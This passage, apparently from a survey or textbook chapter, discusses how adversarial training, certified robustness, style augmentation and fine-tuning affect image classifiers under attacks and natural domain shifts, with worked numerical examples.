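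For the medical test, the networks trained on tissue from four hospitals and classified slides from a fifth. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 2.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Accuracy under attack rose to 61.0% at the new hospital but remained 22 points lower than at the familiar ones. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy held up because pixel changes resemble the differences between hospitals. If the resemblance were close, however, the training should have improved clean accuracy at the new hospital. (The ordinary network was already far more accurate than the one in Gao and colleagues' stain experiment, probably because it started from ImageNet weights and trained on an additional hospital.)

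These results differ from earlier findings on transfer learning, where adversarially trained networks were often better starting points for a new task. Robust features may be useful for fine-tuning on the target but not produce a better classifier without it.

### Guarantees in an unseen domain

AutoAttack can fail to find a harmful change that exists. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee for each image. It classifies many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and returns the most frequent answer. If $p_A$ is the probability of that answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up, no change shorter than

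$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences.

With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows each value to change by about a fifth of one 8-bit brightness level. Adding 0.2 to every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of 78, so the guarantee does not cover even a moderate change in exposure.

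On PACS, a ResNet-50 trained on noisy source images had an average certified radius only about 6% smaller in unseen domains than in the source domains, so the tolerance it learned carried over. With strong noise ($\sigma=0.5$), this training raised plain accuracy from 24% to 86% on source images and from 21% to 69% on target images. The stability does not extend to every shift, since the loss of certified robustness at a new hospital was about four times as large as on PACS.

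The visual difference between domains did not predict the loss either. Of the four PACS domains, photographs were the furthest from the other three by a standard measure of image similarity, yet their average radius for rotation-like changes such as translation was larger than the sources'. Checking whether a guarantee transfers therefore requires computing it on target images.

### Greater reliance on the background

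Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, propose a reason why adversarial training can harm performance on natural shifts. They consider a linear model with weights $\theta$ whose inputs are of two kinds. Core features determine the answer, while spurious features merely accompany it in the training data. If $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the model's ordinary error and $\epsilon$ the attacker's budget, the expected squared error under attack is

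$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2=1-c_1^2.$$

The attack adds a penalty on the size of the weights, measured by a norm $\|\theta\|_q$ that depends on the limits placed on the attacker.

Suppose an animal's shape and its background are two features that always have the same value in training. A model can put a weight of 1 on shape alone or 0.5 on each, and both predict equally well. If the attacker's change has a limited $\ell_2$ length, the most it can shift the model's output is that limit times the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, which is 1 for the first model and 0.71 for the second. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that also uses the background, because the attacker has to divide the change between two features.

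If the limit applies to each feature separately (an $\ell_\infty$ bound, as in the pixel attacks above), the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute weights. This is 1 in both cases, so training favours neither. But if the background feature is three times as large as the shape feature, a weight of one third on background alone produces the same output with a norm of only one third. Training then favours relying entirely on the background, and the model fails when an animal appears somewhere unusual.

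Moayeri and colleagues looked for the same effect in 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half with each type of bound. They compared them with ordinary ResNets on three tests:

- On ObjectNet, with its unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, the robust networks lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet scores would explain. On the corruptions in ImageNet-C, which leave the background in place, they did not.
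- On ImageNet-9, the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes. The drop between the two was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. The ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary one.
- On Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Reversing the backgrounds caused a larger drop in all ten $\ell_2$ networks and in six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks.

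The evidence is strong for $\ell_2$ training. For $\ell_\infty$ training, five or six networks out of ten showed the effect, which is about what chance would produce, though the gaps did tend to grow with the attack budget. Greater reliance on the background would explain the poor result on new camera traps, but this explanation is uncertain because that network used an $\ell_\infty$ bound.

Misleading cues can even help against attacks. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images, slightly raising the red channel for half the classes and the green channel for the other half, with some exceptions. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, if the test images had the same tint. Style augmentation would teach a network to ignore this cue, so in this constructed case, preparing for a natural change of colour could make the network easier to attack.

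### Which natural shifts benefit and which suffer

The effect of pixel-level adversarial training depends on the kind of natural shift. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained networks with a perturbation bound of 4/255 and compared them with normally trained networks on several ImageNet variants. ConvNext-L is a large convolutional network with a newer design than ResNet-50. The figures are accuracies, except for ImageNet-C, where they are weighted errors and lower is better.

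| Test | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ConvNext-L, ordinary | ConvNext-L, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 | 66.1 | 84.3 | 78.1 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 35.4 | 40.3 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Stylised ImageNet | 7.4 | 13.2 | 23.9 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 | 21.8 | 40.1 | 45.1 |
| ObjectNet | 17.9 | 9.1 | 27.1 | 17.7 |
| ImageNet-C error | 76.7 | 84.7 | 44.6 | 59.3 |

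Accuracy on renditions improved by five or six points even though it fell on ordinary photographs. The researchers attribute this to greater use of shape, which drawings preserve better than texture. Using shape more did not help with ObjectNet's new backgrounds and viewpoints, where ResNet-50 lost half its accuracy. Taori and colleagues had also found that adversarially trained models improve on some natural shifts and get worse on others.

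The strength of the training also matters. Wu and colleagues' milder pixel-level fine-tuning, the baseline for AdvBN, lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet-C error by three points, whereas the training by Liu and colleagues raised it by eight. A mild search for harmful pixel changes can work as ordinary data augmentation, but its small benefit on corruptions does not show that the model resists attacks.

The vision transformer ViT is an exception to the overall loss. Adversarial training raised ViT-B's average over ten test sets from 35.8 to 39.1, mostly because of gains on style shifts. Pre-training the same network on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, without adversarial training, raised the average to 51.9, so adversarial training is a poor substitute for more varied data.

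### Style-trained models under attack

Style augmentation has a different purpose from adversarial defence. Wang and colleagues, who generate random styles with a small network, state that they aim for resistance to large distribution shifts rather than to imperceptible attacks. Several studies still test whether augmentation for domain generalisation also offers some protection against attacks.

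The most favourable results come from weak attacks. *Learning to Augment via Implicit Differentiation for Domain Generalization* (2022) introduces AugLearn, which learns how to alter training images. AugLearn clearly lowered the success rate of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), while the common augmentations Cutout and CutMix did not. FGSM takes only one step, so a network can withstand it and still fail against an attack that takes more steps. A version of AugLearn that alters an image's frequencies did better than one that alters its pixels, possibly because attacks mainly change the middle and high frequencies.

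*Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) uses an image generator to add training images and tests the resulting models against projected gradient ascent with varying numbers of steps. They were more accurate on attacked images from the target domain than models trained with MixUp or standard augmentation. A model can beat these baselines and still have low accuracy, however. The ordinary networks that Alhamoud and colleagues attacked with this kind of search were only about 1% accurate on unseen PACS domains.

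Stronger tests give less encouraging results. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many kinds of regularisation and augmentation, and evaluated them with a version of AutoAttack. These choices affected how well the networks generalised to other domains, but better generalisation was sometimes accompanied by lower robustness to attack. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) evaluates augmentations on domain shifts, corruptions and pixel attacks of up to 8/255. But it runs the attacks on CIFAR and ImageNet images and the domain tests on PACS and Office-Home, so it does not measure robustness to attack in an unseen domain.

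None of these tests covers AdvBN, AdvStyle, ASA or RASP. There is little reason to expect these methods to protect much against pixel attacks, because they change a few statistics of each channel, while a pixel attack can combine thousands of small changes that leave those statistics almost the same, as with the linear detector.

### Fine-tuned foundation backbones

Large-scale pre-training helps much more with natural shifts than with attacks. In tests by Liu and colleagues, pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised the largest ViT's average over the ten test sets from 35.4 to 57.4. Under AutoAttack, pre-training made ViTs more robust but Swin transformers less robust.

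Adversarial training worked worse when it started from CLIP's image encoder than when it started from scratch. A ViT-B initialised from CLIP reached 42.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 69.0% on clean images, while the same network trained from scratch reached 49.7% and 74.7%. The researchers suspect that the encoder had to relearn its features because it was no longer trained to match CLIP's text encoder. Other ways of fine-tuning CLIP might preserve more of the original features.

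Developers usually fine-tune a backbone without any defence, and its accuracy and robustness then change in different ways. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025; not the Li behind ICM) followed 231 ViT-B models through fine-tuning with seven methods, testing them repeatedly during training with attacks limited to a very small bound of 1/255. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, several methods brought ordinary accuracy to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%.

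When the researchers fine-tuned on one DomainNet domain and tested on the rest, accuracy on the unseen domains rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off. Further training lowered both slightly, without the steep decline seen under attack. A developer who monitors only these two measures would therefore miss the loss of adversarial robustness.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier averages 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.023 in the direction of the right class. Each feature is almost useless alone, but the classifier is right about 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.046 in the wrong direction reduces accuracy to about 1%. Natural changes that move the features in unrelated directions largely cancel out in the average. Li and colleagues argue that models pick up more of these weak features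 during fine-tuning.

The choice of fine-tuning method affects the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Each method's score is the area under the curve of its best combinations of the two. On Caltech-256, Compacter, which trains small added modules, scored 0.34, while full fine-tuning scored 0.26. But on the unseen DomainNet domains, full fine-tuning did best, with an average peak accuracy of 73%, and training only the final layer did worst, with 61%. The attacks used plain projected gradient ascent, so a stronger attack could lower the robustness figures.

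### Patches, colours and unfamiliar images

Real attackers can change pixels by more than a few brightness levels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which seemingly minor physical alterations to road signs could make a vehicle's classifier misread stop signs. A printed patch changes a small area by a large amount. In the linear detector above, a 50 by 50 pixel patch covers 5% of the image. Replacing mid-grey pixels there with black and white can move the score by 12.5, over six times as much as changing every pixel by 1/255. Neither small pixel changes nor whole-image style changes represent this kind of attack well.

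A physical attack must also work under natural shifts, because the light, distance and angle vary between photographs of the same sign. Sehwag and colleagues note that attackers allow for this by optimising a change over many such variations. Attackers can also use ideas from domain generalisation. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2023) starts from the idea that images in other styles can help an attack work on networks it was not designed for, just as they help a classifier work in new domains.

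Attackers can also exploit colour and style. Someone who controls the lighting or edits an uploaded image can search for the most damaging tint, as AdvStyle does during training. Training on the results of such a search does not guarantee resistance, since a network fine-tuned with AdvBN still failed on most images perturbed by AdvBN's own search. An attack limited to six colour statistics is easier to test for than a pixel attack. Ten values for each statistic give a million combinations, which a fast network could process for one image in minutes, but the channel statistics inside a network are far too numerous to test this way.

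An attacker may also start from an image that belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Sehwag and colleagues altered such images until a network confidently assigned them to a class of the attacker's choice. Against robustly trained networks, this attack succeeded up to four times as often as one starting from a normal test image. Adversarial training makes a network robust on images close to its training images, and an unrelated image is far from them.

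The best detectors for unfamiliar inputs recognised close to 85% of unaltered images from outside the classifier's classes, but missed up to 99.8% of those deliberately altered to look familiar. Similar alterations also fooled a commercial content moderation service and traffic sign classifiers. Including a few of these altered images in robust training helped, even against image collections not used in training.

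### Attacks through re-estimated statistics

Methods such as AdaBN add another point of attack, because someone who adds images to a batch can change the results for everyone else's.

Suppose that a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 across 90 genuine images. A value of 7 then normalises to 1. If an attacker adds 10 images with a mean of 15 and the same standard deviation, the mean of the batch becomes 6 and its standard deviation 3.6. The same value of 7 now normalises to 0.28, although the attacker has not changed the image it comes from. If later layers treat normalised values above 0.5 as a sign of disease, the network will miss that sign.

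The example follows from AdaBN's formula, but how much damage an attacker could do in a real network depends on the later layers. The risk is small for a laboratory that photographs its own plates and much larger for an online service that mixes uploads from many people in one batch. The service can instead compute the statistics once from images of known origin and freeze them, but it will then not adapt to later changes.

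### The case for training against both, and its cost

A system exposed to attackers also has to work in fog and at new sites, so ideally the same network would have both kinds of robustness. Some measures help with both. Liu and colleagues added standard augmentation and other refinements to the adversarial training of a Swin transformer, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.7% to 55.6% and its clean accuracy from 73.9% to 76.6%. Most of the improvement came from Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

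Training against several attacks faces the same difficulty as training on several domains, since robustness to one does not ensure robustness to another. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore treat each attack as a domain and apply REx, a domain generalisation method. It adds the variance of the losses to their average:

$$L_{\mathrm{REx}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{D\in\mathcal{D}}L_D+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{D\in\mathcal{D}}(L_D).$$

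If the losses on clean images and two attacks are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2, the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.087. With $\beta=10$, the objective is 1.67. A network with a loss of 0.9 on all three has a higher average but an objective of 0.9, so it is better under the REx criterion.

On CIFAR-10, REx raised accuracy from 16.9%, the best earlier result, to 23.5% when an attacker could choose any attack from a combined set. The network still failed on about three quarters of the images. REx also helped against attacks absent from training but, as in the example, it often lowered accuracy on clean images and on the easier attacks.

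Adversarial training also takes more computation. With five search steps and a loss on both clean and altered images, each update needs about seven forward and backward passes instead of one.

Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction $p$ of the images is under attack and every error costs the same, adversarial training is better when

$$p>\frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}+\Delta_{\text{attack}}},$$

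where $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean accuracy it loses and $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ the accuracy under attack it gains. With the target results of Alhamoud and colleagues, the threshold is about 3% at the new hospital, 8% on PACS and 81% at new camera traps. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold on PACS falls below 1%, but at the camera traps it is still about 30%. A wildlife survey with no likely attacker would therefore lose accuracy for nothing, while a service that screens uploads from people trying to evade it may have good reason to accept the loss.
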